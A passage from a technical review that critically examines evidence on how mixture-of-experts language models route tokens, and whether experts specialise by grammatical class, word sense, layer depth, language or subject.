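| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 6 of 64 | 43.6% | 9.4% | 4.6 | 0.80 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 38.9% | 6.7% | 5.8 | 0.82 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 48.8% | 12.5% | 3.9 | 0.75 |

The ratios overstate the effect because the uniform baseline doesn't account for experts that receive many tokens of every kind. Choosing the k most-used experts after seeing the counts raises the score further.

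A different measure in the same paper avoids the problem of uneven load. Antoine and colleagues compared each expert's mix of parts of speech with the mix in the whole text, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two are the same. The average divergence ranged from 0.21 in DBRX to 0.73 in Qwen1.5-MoE. The least skewed experts scored between 0.04 and 0.16. For the most skewed expert in each layer, the average ranged from 0.40 in Mixtral to 1.92 in Qwen1.5-MoE. If the unit is nats, an expert would score 1.92 if it received only one part of speech and that part of speech made up 15 per cent of the text. With thousands of tokens per expert, sampling noise is far too small to explain the higher values. So the routing bias is real in all six models, and in some of them a few experts are strongly selective.

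Part of this could still come from token identity alone. In the layer of Phi-3.5-MoE where each class was most concentrated, the top two experts took 85 per cent of the routing for punctuation, compared with 61 per cent for nouns, 62 for verbs and 58 for adjectives. Even random hash routing would concentrate punctuation on a few experts. Nouns are a better test because there are thousands of them and none is dominant, so a random hash would spread them almost evenly. Their concentration suggests that the router sends similar words to the same experts, although that layer's uneven load may contribute.

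The prediction accuracies are weaker evidence than they seem. Guessing the most common part of speech for each word form was right 91 per cent of the time, more often than any of the networks. Antoine and colleagues reply that the networks had a harder task because they never saw the word, but the word can be inferred from the route. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Nuriyev and Kulp recovered 91.2 per cent of input tokens from the chosen experts alone. Antoine and colleagues also split their data by token and not by word, so the same words occurred in training and testing. A network could have learned that the typical route of "house" goes with the label "noun" without learning any pattern shared by nouns in general. Testing on words absent from the training data would rule this out,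 as would testing only on words such as "record", which can be a noun or a verb.

Frequency is another possible confound, because function words such as "the", "of" and "were" are also among the most common words. A router that only separated common words from rare ones would therefore appear to have learned grammar. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, checked this in small models of 76 to 84 million parameters, with 1,024 tiny experts in each of eight layers. They tested whether the router placed the 50 most frequent content words, such as "time" and "city", nearer to function words or to other content words. Grouping by grammar fitted better than grouping by frequency in every layer, and the gap grew with depth. The router also separated function words from content words in 15 pairs matched for frequency. These results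 are evidence against frequency as the whole explanation, although 15 pairs is a small sample and the router is unusual in comparing directions in a 64-dimensional space.

The split between function and content words also appears in *What Gets Activated* (2026), which associates "what" and "how" with one group of experts and words like "revolution" and "treaty" with another. The tokens it lists are representative examples, so they add little evidence of how strong the split is.

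### The same word with a different meaning

None of this shows whether the router distinguishes two meanings of one word. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues tested this in six models from the DeepSeek, Mixtral and Llama 4 families (*Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, 2025). They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, in either the same sense or different senses. "Carry", for example, means different things when people carry camping gear and when sound carries over water. They asked each model to define the word in its context, then compared the experts it used for same-sense and different-sense pairs.

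Their score corrects for chance. If the router picks k of N experts and two tokens share o of them, the score is (o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N), which is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. In all six models the score was higher when the sense was the same (p < 0.001), but the differences were small, at most about 0.06. DeepSeek-R1 picks 8 of 256 experts, so random sets would share 0.25 experts on average. A difference of 0.06 is therefore 0.06 × (8 − 0.25), or about half an expert. In a Llama 4 model, which picks one routed expert per token, the same difference means that about six more pairs in a hundred share their expert. Overlap was also well above chance when the senses differed.

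Olson and colleagues present this as a challenge to the view that routing is primarily token-based. It refutes the strict version of that view, in which context has no effect. But a word keeps most of its experts when its meaning changes, as one would expect if token identity matters most. Sentences that use a word in the same sense also tend to be about similar things, so the router may be responding to the topic rather than the sense. And the prompt asks for a definition, which makes the word's meaning central to the task, so the effect could be weaker on ordinary text.

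In a companion test, Olson and colleagues kept the sentence and replaced the word. In "My last show was glorious!", they swapped "glorious" for "splendid", which keeps the meaning, or for "notable", which changes it. The substitute closer in meaning shared more experts with the original in all six models. This is good evidence that words with similar meanings share experts, but weaker evidence about the role of context, because a model may represent "glorious" and "splendid" similarly before it has processed the rest of the sentence.

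Ternovtsii and Bilak give one example of a much larger effect. The experts chosen for "bank" in "muddy river bank" and in "The central bank" overlapped by only 14 per cent at the first routing step. But this is a single pair of phrases, and they do not report the overlap between two phrases about rivers for comparison. With 1,024 experts to choose from, even a small change in the hidden state might replace most of those chosen.

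### How the pattern changes with depth

Before the first layer, a token's hidden state contains little except the token itself, and each attention step adds information from the context, so token identity should matter most in early layers. Hayashi and colleagues measured this in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers and picks 8 of 256 experts. They had the model write 851 versions of a sorting function in C and compared the experts picked at corresponding positions. The table covers pairs of programs that compiled to different instructions, and it converts the average overlap into an approximate number of shared experts. Two random sets would share about 0.25 experts on average.

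| Layer | Shared experts, same token | Shared experts, different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 of 8 | 1.5 of 8 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| 14 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| 38 | 4.6 | 1.7 |

Hayashi and colleagues found that identical tokens share fewer experts after the first layer, and that different tokens share the most in the middle of the model. They conclude that token identity dominates in the first layers and context in the middle ones, but their figures support only the weaker claim that context has more influence in the middle. Even there, the overlap is more than twice as high for identical tokens as for different ones.

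Some of the overlap between different tokens also comes from experts that run for a large share of all tokens. At layer 14, one expert ran for 67 per cent of tokens, so two unrelated tokens would both use it about 45 per cent of the time. That expert alone would produce more overlap than random selection would across all eight experts together.

The programs all came from one prompt, so their contexts were much more alike than in ordinary text. Hayashi and colleagues followed 20 pairs of programs from the point where each pair split. Averaged over layers, the number of experts shared by identical tokens fell from 5.9 to about 3.6 after 200 tokens. This suggests that token identity would matter even less in very different contexts, but would still matter.

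Results from other models partly agree. In the study of word senses, the difference between same and different senses was largest in the middle layers. Antoine and colleagues found that in three of their six models, deleting the first layers' routing harmed part-of-speech prediction more than deleting the last layers' routing. *OpenMoE*, however, reports no significant differences between layers.

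Mohamud and colleagues seem to have found the reverse. They listed the 20 most frequent tokens for each expert in their small models, using about 4.5 million tokens of web text. The lists were noisier in the early layers, and stable groups of punctuation, function words and numbers appeared only from the middle layers on. But a layer can route tokens consistently without sorting them into groups that people would recognise. Random hash routing always sends the same token to the same expert, yet the experts' lists look like noise. The early layers could also be routing tokens consistently.

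### Receiving punctuation and doing punctuation

An expert that receives most of a model's commas is more likely to help predict what follows a comma, or to pass on the information that a clause has ended, than to help decide where commas go. When a language model processes a comma, it predicts the token after it. The model predicts the comma itself one position earlier, where the input is usually an ordinary word and the router may pick other experts. Lewis and colleagues suggest something similar for their lists, that tokens which share an expert may tend to have similar continuations.

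Each of Ternovtsii and Bilak's tiny experts responds to a single direction in the hidden state and writes a single direction back, which a researcher can translate into the tokens that the expert makes more or less likely. Ternovtsii and Bilak estimate that about 8 per cent of the experts respond to one kind of token and promote another. Some, for example, respond to verb stems and promote suffixes. A researcher would call these verb experts if labelling them by the tokens they receive, but suffix experts if labelling them by their output.

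They also tested labels based on output by blocking the router from choosing particular labelled experts, one at a time. Blocking the expert for words about time lowered the probability of such words by 33.7 per cent on relevant prompts, and blocking the one for places lowered the probability of place words by 23.2 per cent. Blocking the experts for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect (0.0 and 0.4 per cent), because the router rarely chose them on the test prompts. So an accurate label for an expert's output doesn't show that the model relies on that expert.

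Blocking random experts for comparison had no effect. This is a weak control, because a random expert out of 1,024 would almost never have run anyway. Blocking another expert that was active on the same prompt would have shown whether the effect was specific to the labelled one. It is also unclear how far the results apply to ordinary experts, which are full networks with many input and output directions.

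In a full-sized model, one could ablate the expert that receives the most punctuation and measure how much prediction error rises just after punctuation marks, just before them, and everywhere else. One could then compare these results with those from ablating another expert that is equally active on punctuation. The studies that sorted experts by token lists or parts of speech did not run this test. Given how redundant Engmann and colleagues found experts to be, the ablation might have little effect even if the expert has a strong preference for punctuation.

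### How strong the preferences are

The best-replicated finding about experts is that routing depends partly on a token's class. It appears in models from 2017 to 2026, with learned routers of several designs, with and without a load-balancing penalty, and with eight to thousands of experts per layer. No comparable evidence shows that most experts each have their own class.

Ternovtsii and Bilak's counts indicate how strongly experts usually specialise. Function words make up about 25 per cent of their text. In each layer, between 30 and 40 per cent of experts favour function words by an odds ratio of more than 1.5, which means that more than a third of the tokens each expert receives are function words. For an odds ratio above 10, the share must exceed roughly 77 per cent. In the first layer, 77 of the 1,024 experts meet this higher threshold, and for the most extreme of these the share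 is above 98 per cent.

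## Do experts specialise in languages?

*ST-MoE* (2022) reports no sign that experts specialised by language in a model trained on several languages. Some division by language might be expected if routing depends largely on the kind of token, since French and Japanese, for example, have few tokens in common. But the encoder had experts for much the same classes of token as in the English model, and these classes included tokens from different languages. One expert received both "for" and "pour", and another received "of", "von" and "les" along with common Chinese and Japanese particles. The model's developers judged this from examples, so they could have missed a mild preference for one language.

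The developers attribute the result to load balancing. Their model balanced the load within small groups of usually two to four sequences, each in a single language. Suppose a layer has four experts and k = 1, and the router reserves two experts for English and two for French. On a group that is half English and half French, the load is even and the balancing penalty is at its minimum of 1. On an all-English group, the French experts are unused and the penalty doubles to 2. Training therefore leads the router to use every expert for every language. A penalty computed over a large batch of many languages would not have this effect. They tried a global penalty, but it usually worsened both the balance and the model's performance.

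Even with large batches, load balancing limits how selective an expert can be for a rare language, as for any rare class. If a layer's 128 experts share the load evenly, a language that makes up 0.1 per cent of the training text can supply only about an eighth of one expert's tokens.

### Early, middle and late layers

Later researchers measured routing on translations of the same text and did find differences between languages. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, studied four open models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, GPT-OSS-20B and OLMoE. They ran sentences from FLORES-200, a translation dataset, through each model in English and 12 other languages, including French, Chinese, Bengali and Bambara. For each sentence and layer, they averaged the router's probabilities over all tokens. They then computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between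 this average and the English version's, and divided the result by an upper limit that depends on how evenly the probabilities are spread.

In Qwen3, the divergence from English was high in the first and last layers and much lower in between for every language. The other models mostly showed the same U-shaped pattern. Phi-3.5-MoE, however, used the same few experts for all languages in its first layer. OLMoE, a model trained on English, showed the U-shape for French and Chinese but not for most other languages.

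Dividing by the upper limit could exaggerate the differences in early layers, where the limit is low because the probabilities are most evenly spread. But Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, found the same pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B without this division. They counted how often the router chose each expert on 900 translated reading-comprehension items per language, then computed the divergence between the languages' counts. Routing was most similar across languages in the middle layers, whether or not the languages were related.

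In the middle layers, routing is also correlated with how well a model performs in a language. Bandarkar and colleagues compared each language's routing divergence from English with the model's accuracy on reading questions about the same passages. In OLMoE's middle layers the correlation was between −0.80 and −0.95, so languages in which the model was more accurate had routing closer to that of English. In GPT-OSS the correlation was only −0.40 to −0.60. With 12 languages, a correlation of −0.5 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.83 to +0.10, so the evidence from GPT-OSS alone is weak.

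In the last layers, tokens from the same sentence shared far more experts when the sentence was not in English. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that these layers have many experts for English and few for other languages, because the models learned to balance the load across experts on mostly English text.

### Switching off one language's experts

To find experts tied to one language, Chen and colleagues took the 15 most-used experts per layer for each of ten languages. They called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than 40 per cent of the sum of the expert's selection rates across all ten. This means an exclusive expert is selected for its language at more than six times its average rate for the other nine. That is a strong routing bias, but "exclusive" overstates it. If Swahili made up 0.1 per cent of ordinary text, only about 0.6 per cent of the tokens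 reaching an expert just above the threshold for Swahili would be Swahili.

The label also depends on which languages are compared. An expert that served English, French, German and Spanish equally would count as shared, because each language would account for only 25 per cent. Bengali has no such close relatives among the ten languages. Chen and colleagues found few exclusive experts for languages such as French and German and more for Bengali and Swahili. They conclude that languages such as French and German rely on shared experts, but the choice of languages could explain some of the difference.

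Their ablations are more informative. They blocked the router from choosing a language's exclusive experts in five early, five middle or five late layers, so other experts ran instead. They then gave the model 250 school mathematics problems in that language. The table shows the percentage it solved and, for the late layers, the percentage of answers it wrote in the right language.

| Language | Solved, no experts blocked | Early blocked | Middle blocked | Late blocked | Right language, no experts blocked | Right language, late blocked |
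|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 84.0 | 72.4 | 97.6 | 24.8 |
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 48.0 | 20.4 | 90.8 | 85.6 |
| German | 88.8 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 12.4 |
| French | 86.4 | 87.2 | 86.4 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 3.6 |
| Spanish | 92.8 | 92.4 | 92.8 | 91.2 | 95.6 | 90.4 |
| Japanese | 85.6 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 82.8 | 74.8 | 50.8 |
| Chinese | 90.0 | 84.4 | 90.0 | 87.6 | 95.2 | 89.2 |
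| English | 92.8 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

Without the French experts in its late layers, the model solved French problems as well as before but almost stopped answering in French. The same happened with German, but hardly at all with Spanish. Even when Chen and colleagues told the model which language to write in, the share of output in French fell from 90.8 to 13.1 per cent. The French and German experts therefore help the model write in those languages.

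Blocking another language's late experts barely changed the language of the answers. But experts exclusive to Bengali seldom run on French text anyway, so this control has much the same weakness as Ternovtsii and Bilak's control with random experts. The comparison between depths is also uneven, because the middle layers have fewer exclusive experts and Chen and colleagues therefore blocked fewer there. That may partly explain why blocking them had so little effect.

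Early experts labelled as specific to one language also affect others. When Chen and colleagues blocked the Bengali ones, the Swahili score fell by 20.4 points, and blocking the Swahili ones lowered the Bengali score by 12.0. The Swahili score was generally sensitive to blocking, but blocking the early experts for English, German, Spanish or French lowered it by only 4 to 7 points. Bengali and Swahili are unrelated and use different scripts, but both are rare in the training data, so some of these experts may handle unfamiliar text.

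### Experts that languages share

If a model does worse in Swahili partly because it doesn't use the experts it uses in English, making the router choose those experts more often should help. Bandarkar and colleagues identified experts that run much more often on English mathematics than on general English text. They raised these experts' scores in the middle layers, or forced the router to choose them, while the model worked on problems in ten other languages. Average accuracy rose from 76.4 to 78.0 per cent in Qwen3, from 57.5 to 58.9 in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9 to 71.5 in GPT-OSS. Accuracy on medical questions rose by about one percentage point.

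English accuracy on the mathematics problems fell slightly in all three models, so the intervention did not simply make the models better at mathematics. But the effects varied widely, from a gain of 9.6 points for Swahili in GPT-OSS to a loss of 4.4 points for Thai in Qwen3. Bandarkar and colleagues tuned its strength and the number of experts for each model. If they tuned on the test questions, the gains are somewhat inflated.

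They also report that no expert was specialised both for a task (mathematics or medicine) and for a language other than English, and they interpret this as a modular separation of language from task skills. But the lists they compared are short. For the mathematics test, they selected 22 of the 3,584 experts in Qwen3's middle layers. If 100 of those 3,584 were language experts, a random set of 22 would include none of them about half the time. The lack of overlap would be stronger evidence if it held at looser thresholds, which give longer lists.

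Chen and colleagues tried a similar intervention, steering Qwen3's middle layers towards experts used for English or Chinese. Average accuracy over six languages rose from 80.8 to 82.7 per cent with the English experts and to 81.5 with the Chinese ones. They argue that steering works best between related languages, but their German results don't fit this claim. German gained nothing from English, its close relative, and 0.8 points from Chinese, as Japanese did. The scores move in steps of 0.8 points, which suggests 125 questions per language, so each of these gains is probably one extra correct answer.

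In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) later found more direct evidence that languages share experts. They asked Qwen3-30B-A3B and the larger GLM-4.5-Air the same factual questions in 12 to 42 languages and kept those that a model answered correctly in some languages but not in others. For each question, they looked for experts with consistently higher routing weights in the languages where the model answered correctly. To avoid selecting language experts, they excluded the outer layers and subtracted each expert's average weight in the language concerned. They also excluded experts that were prominent on many questions.

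This left at most 25 experts per question. Switching them off turned 48.0 per cent of GLM's correct answers into wrong ones, and 35.5 per cent of Qwen3's. Switching off the experts selected for a different question turned only about 7 per cent wrong, and switching off random experts 4 to 5 per cent. With a question's own experts off, GLM could no longer answer 69 of 381 questions in any language. At least some experts therefore matter for the same fact across languages.

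However, neither comparison set consists of experts that were equally active on the question, so part of the effect may come from removing highly active experts. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn also averaged the routing weights over the whole exchange, including the model's answer. Some of the experts they found may therefore process the words of the correct answer, especially names that look alike in many languages, instead of helping the model recall it. Measuring routing only on the question would avoid this problem.

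### Script, language or skill

Three things could explain why two languages use different experts. First, their scripts and vocabularies differ, so the router receives different tokens, and the different expert use may be another case of sorting by token class. Second, the router may respond to the language itself, even on tokens that both languages use. Third, the model may be better at one language than the other. The table lists controls that could help separate these explanations. It includes *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues, 2026), which compared Hebrew with English.

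| Control | What stays the same | What could still explain a difference | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations of the same text | Topic | Script and vocabulary, language, skill | Bandarkar and colleagues; Chen and colleagues; Bar Joseph and colleagues |
| One language in two scripts | Language | Script, skill in reading each script | Bandarkar and colleagues, for Arabic |
| Two languages in one script | Script | Vocabulary, language, skill | Such pairs are in the data, but not as a separate test |
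| Identical tokens, such as numbers and names, in two languages | Token identity | Language, skill, other context | None of these studies |
| One model before and after more training in a language | Script and language | Skill, other effects of the training | Bar Joseph and colleagues |

Script matters in at least some layers. At the final layer of Qwen3, Chen and colleagues found similar routing for languages that are related or have similar writing systems. They describe the pattern as one of language families, but one of their clusters contains Chinese and Japanese, which are unrelated and share many characters. Script alone could also produce "exclusive" experts for languages such as Bengali. None of the other nine languages in that comparison uses Bengali letters, so a router that responded only to the letters would appear to respond to the language.

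Script can't be the main explanation in the middle layers. Bandarkar and colleagues found that routing there was much more similar between standard Arabic and Arabic in Latin letters than between unrelated languages. Bambara, which the models barely understand, is further evidence. It uses the Latin alphabet, as English does, yet its routing stayed far from English in all layers, while Chinese came closer in the middle layers, even in OLMoE. But Bandarkar and colleagues report the Arabic comparison only for the middle layers, and routing differs most between languages in the outer ones.

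Egyptian Arabic would be a good test case, because people write it in both Arabic and Latin letters. *MixtureKit* (2025) describes a model with an expert for each script, but its developers deliberately trained those experts separately. Running the same Egyptian sentences in both scripts through an ordinary MoE would show whether routing in its early and late layers depends on the script or the language.

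The best evidence on the role of a model's skill in a language comes from Bar Joseph and colleagues, who trained two models further on text that was 60 per cent Hebrew and 40 per cent English. Before this training, both models sent Hebrew tokens to a much narrower set of experts than English tokens in the last layers. Afterwards, Hebrew was spread more evenly than English in most layers. The concentration of Hebrew in the last layers disappeared in Nemotron-3-Nano and shrank in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The Hebrew script had not changed, so it can't fully explain the original pattern.

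Greater skill in Hebrew may have caused the change, but so may load balancing. Once most of the training text is Hebrew, the router has to spread Hebrew tokens across many experts to keep the load even, however good the model is at Hebrew. When Bar Joseph and colleagues switched off the balancing penalty in a trial run, routing stayed closer to the original. Reporting the routing from that run alongside its Hebrew test scores would help separate the two causes.

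Their counts of language experts are harder to interpret. They report that the number of experts specialised for Hebrew or English fell from 72 to 41 of 128 in Qwen3, and from 34 to 1 in Nemotron. An expert counts as specialised if its average routing probability is about 22 per cent higher in one language than in the other. But they averaged experts with the same number across layers. The numbering is arbitrary, so opposite preferences in different layers can cancel out, and a model with many language preferences could appear to have almost none.

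The late French experts in Qwen3 are the best candidates for specialisation in a language itself. Blocking a few experts removes the model's French but not its ability to solve the problem. Neither script nor skill easily explains this, because French, German, Spanish and English share an alphabet and the model is good at all four. Vocabulary might explain it, since late layers prepare the choice of the next token and these experts may simply make French words more likely. Testing whether they also run on numbers and names within French text would show how far they respond to the language beyond its words.

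Some experts in the outer layers are therefore preferred for French, but "a French expert" is a misleading description. Each layer has its own experts, French text uses many of them, and the middle layers route different languages to many of the same experts. In the last five layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a few experts largely determine whether the model answers in French. Nobody has yet shown this in a second model, or shown that those experts could produce French without the others.

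## Do experts specialise in subjects such as law, mathematics or code?

Subjects are harder to test than languages, because English texts on law and biology share most of their words. Researchers also rarely have texts that differ only in subject. Many use parts of the Pile, which is divided by source, and the sources also differ in format. For example, arXiv papers are full of LaTeX, a markup language for formulas, while PubMed abstracts are mostly plain prose.

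### Mixtral and the first searches for subject experts

In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) looked for experts that specialise in fields such as mathematics, biology and philosophy. Their model, Mixtral 8x7B, has 32 layers, each with eight experts, and uses two experts per layer for each token. For the first layer, a middle layer and the last layer, they plotted the share of each source's tokens that went to each expert. They found no obvious pattern by topic. The plots for arXiv papers, PubMed abstracts and philosophy papers were very similar in all three layers. Only a set of synthetic mathematics exercises differed slightly, and they attributed this to the exercises' artificial and narrow language. They compared the plots by eye, so they could have missed small biases, but an expert devoted to one field would have stood out.

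They also measured how often neighbouring tokens had the same first-choice expert. A document rarely changes subject from one word to the next, so if experts specialised by subject, neighbouring tokens would nearly always have the same first choice.

| Source | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub (code) | 14.9% | 28.1% | 19.7% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 14.1% | 28.4% | 19.7% |
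| arXiv | 14.0% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| PubMed abstracts | 14.2% | 24.6% | 22.0% |
| Wikipedia | 14.4% | 23.6% | 25.3% |
| Random choice | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

In the middle layer, neighbouring tokens had the same first-choice expert about twice as often as chance would produce, but far from always. The rates were similar for code, medicine and encyclopedia articles. Neighbouring tokens share much of their context, so a router that responded to any kind of context would produce some repetition. The chance rate is calculated as if all eight experts handled equal numbers of tokens, and an uneven load would raise it.

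The repetition rate also limits how dominant one expert can be. If an expert is the first choice for a share p of a source's tokens, two random tokens from that source have the same first choice with probability at least p² + (1 − p)²/7. This minimum reaches the repetition rate of 28 per cent when p is about one half. Assuming neighbouring tokens are at least as likely as random pairs to share a first choice, no expert in the middle layer was the first choice for much more than half of the code or mathematics tokens.

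*OpenMoE* found that most experts did not specialise by domain. They did not divide programming languages among themselves either, even rare ones such as Assembly and BlitzMax. The paper found clearer patterns when it compared kinds of task, especially mathematics.

### Stronger biases in OLMoE and DeepSeek's test models

*OLMoE* reports much larger differences between sources. The model has 16 layers of 64 experts and uses eight experts in each layer for each token. Its developers measured how often each expert was selected on each source, which they call domain specialisation, and compared this with the 12.5 per cent expected if all experts were used equally. On specialised sources, many experts were selected far more or far less often than that. One expert in the first layer ran for nearly every arXiv token.

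At an even load, that expert's lift on arXiv would be close to the maximum of 8, although only a small part of the expert's tokens on ordinary text would come from arXiv. Vocabulary alone can't easily explain this result, because scientific papers contain many ordinary words and expert use was much more balanced on C4, a broad collection of web pages. So the router probably sent words such as "the" to this expert more often in papers than on web pages.

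The developers also computed the load-balancing penalty on several sources after training. A higher penalty means the model uses its experts less evenly. The penalty was 9.1 on C4, 13.9 on GitHub and 14.5 on Wikipedia. Expert use was therefore at least as uneven on Wikipedia as on code, even though Wikipedia covers almost every subject. This suggests that the router responds to a source's style or format as well as its subject.

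*OLMoE*'s percentages for tokens such as "GHz" come from another measure, vocabulary specialisation. Counting only the first-choice expert, chance would give 1.6 per cent. *OLMoE* reports the measure for the token the model reads, the token that actually comes next and the token the model predicts. Vocabulary specialisation was higher in later layers, which were also more specialised for the predicted token. Some of a late expert's bias towards a subject may therefore come from the words the model is about to write.

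OLMoE's developers applied their domain measure to Mixtral and found close to even use of experts in every layer and source. They suggest that this is because Mixtral began as copies of a dense model. Expert size could also contribute, because a large expert may combine preferences that small experts would show separately. If the lifts of 64 small experts on law had a standard deviation of 0.5, merging them at random into eight large experts would reduce it to about 0.18.

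The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also shows experts whose load clearly differs between sources, but the evidence comes from two 16-billion-parameter test models, not the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 itself. One test model had a penalty that balanced the load across experts within each text. The other balanced it only over large batches, a looser constraint. For three parts of the Pile, DeepSeek's researchers divided each expert's load by the load it would have if all experts were used equally. In every layer, these ratios varied more between sources in the model with the looser constraint.

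The comparison is useful because both models come from the same developer and are the same size. But the report presents the loads as heat maps without a summary statistic, and it gives no evidence that the stronger preferences improve the model. In separate tests, balancing over batches lowered validation loss from 2.258 to 2.253 in models with one billion parameters and from 2.085 to 2.080 in models with three billion. The looser constraint could have produced this small gain in ways unrelated to the stronger preferences.

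### The Mixtral test on a newer model

These models all date from 2024 or earlier. *RouterInterp* repeats the Mixtral analysis on GPT-OSS-20B, using about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, including scientific papers, legal text and code. It computes each expert's lift on each source. The model picks 4 of 32 experts for each token, so the lift can be at most 8 if the load is even.

In an early, a middle and a late layer, most lifts were close to 1, although a few of the experts that the paper plots individually had strong peaks, for example on GitHub or arXiv. *RouterInterp* argues that if experts were dedicated to subjects, most lifts would be near 0 and a few would be very high. The results are good evidence against a division of the experts by source, but they do not rule out weaker preferences. For any source, the average lift over a layer's experts, weighted by how often each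 is used, is exactly 1. Because the paper finds that most lifts are at or below 1, some must be above it.

Routing can differ much more between code and prose. In the 35-billion-parameter model, it diverged strongly between code and Wikipedia text. But code differs from prose in vocabulary, punctuation and layout, so the two are much easier to tell apart than law and biology.

### A "standing committee" of experts

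In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang and colleagues tested subjects that share one format. They used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and grouped the subjects into nine domains, such as chemistry, humanities, and business and law. Their method looks for a "standing committee", a small group of experts that leads the routing in nearly every domain:

1. Run each question through the model and record the router's probabilities for all experts in each layer, using only the last token of the prompt.
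2. Average these probabilities over the questions in each domain.
3. Keep the domains whose questions have routing that is similar within the domain and distinct from that of other domains.
4. Rank the experts in each domain and keep those that are among the top k in more than 80 per cent of domains. With nine domains, this means at least eight.
5. From these candidates, select each expert for which no other has both a better average rank and a steadier one. The selected experts are the layer's committee.

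They applied this to three models. The table gives the overlap between domains as a Jaccard index, and the next row converts this index into an approximate number of shared experts.

| | OLMoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer and k | 64, 8 | 64, 6 | 128, 8 |
| Average overlap between domains' top k | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Shared experts | 7.5 of 8 | 5.6 of 6 | 7.4 of 8 |
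| Committee size | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–5 |
| Committee's share of routing, median layer | 28% | 42% | 40% |
| Lowest and highest share | 14.5–44.0% | 20.4–70.5% | 14.2–67.0% |
| Layers in which the share exceeds half | 0 of 16 | 10 of 26 | 5 of 48 |

The strongest result is the overlap between the sets of experts that different domains use. Two random sets of eight experts out of 64 would share one expert on average, but in OLMoE two domains share more than seven. DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has two always-active experts for common knowledge, yet the sets of routed experts that different domains use overlap just as much.

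The evidence for a dominant committee is weaker. In Wang and colleagues' results by layer, the committee receives a majority of the routing in only 15 of the 90 layers, and in none of OLMoE's. In most layers, then, the experts they call peripheral receive most of the routing. This contradicts their abstract, which says that the committee "consistently captures the majority of routing mass".

Much of the committee's share also follows from its definition. An expert that is among the chosen k for every question receives about 1/k of the routing even if the router has no further preference for it. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the four-member committee receives 70.5 per cent of the routing, the highest share in the study, compared with the 66.7 per cent that four of six equally weighted experts would receive.

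Wang and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, as further evidence of concentration. It is 0 if all experts receive equal routing and approaches 1 if one expert receives everything. They found 0.896 in OLMoE, 0.921 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.947 in Qwen3, and suggest that a few experts dominate more when the pool is larger. But if the same k of a model's E experts shared all the routing equally, the coefficient would be 1 − k/E, or 0.875, 0.906 and 0.938. Using the same k experts each time therefore accounts for nearly all of the measured inequality and for its increase from model to model.

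### How far the exam format explains the committee

MMLU prompts all consist of a question, four options and a request for an answer. Wang and colleagues recorded the routing only at the last token. If each prompt ended with the same cue, such as "Answer:", as is common with this benchmark, that token was identical in every prompt, and the model always had to choose one of four letters next. A router that depends strongly on token identity would then pick nearly the same experts for law and chemistry, even if the two subjects used different experts earlier in the prompt.

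OLMoE's balanced use of experts on web text fits this explanation. If each expert runs for about an eighth of all tokens, none can be active throughout every text. But a committee member could run for certain kinds of token in every subject, including those at the end of an exam question.

Wang and colleagues tried to rule out the format as the cause by repeating the analysis on 1,000 texts from a multilingual version of C4. They again found committees of one to four experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. But they divided these texts into four groups by language, not by subject, so the test cannot show whether subjects share experts outside exams. In the 14 layers they report, only eight of the 28 C4 committee members were also in the same layer's MMLU committee. About one would recur by chance, so a few experts do seem to be used very broadly. Most committee members, however, depend on the kind of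 text, though the change in languages may have contributed as well as the change in format.

The committees also depend on k. When Wang and colleagues reduced k from 8 to 6 in OLMoE, only 39 per cent of the original members remained.

To test whether the committees matter, they switched off one layer's committee at a time in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and gave it MMLU again.

| Committee switched off | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
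|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| Layer 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| Layer 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| Layer 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

The effects are large, especially as the committee in layer 10 is a single expert. But the pattern looks more like a failure to answer in the required form than a loss of knowledge. The model left more than a third of the questions unanswered. With layer 26's committee switched off, only about 5 per cent of the answers it did give were correct, whereas guessing among four options would get 25 per cent right. One explanation is that many of the answers counted as wrong were not valid options. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare the committees with random or equally active experts, so it is unclear how much the committee members differ from other experts.

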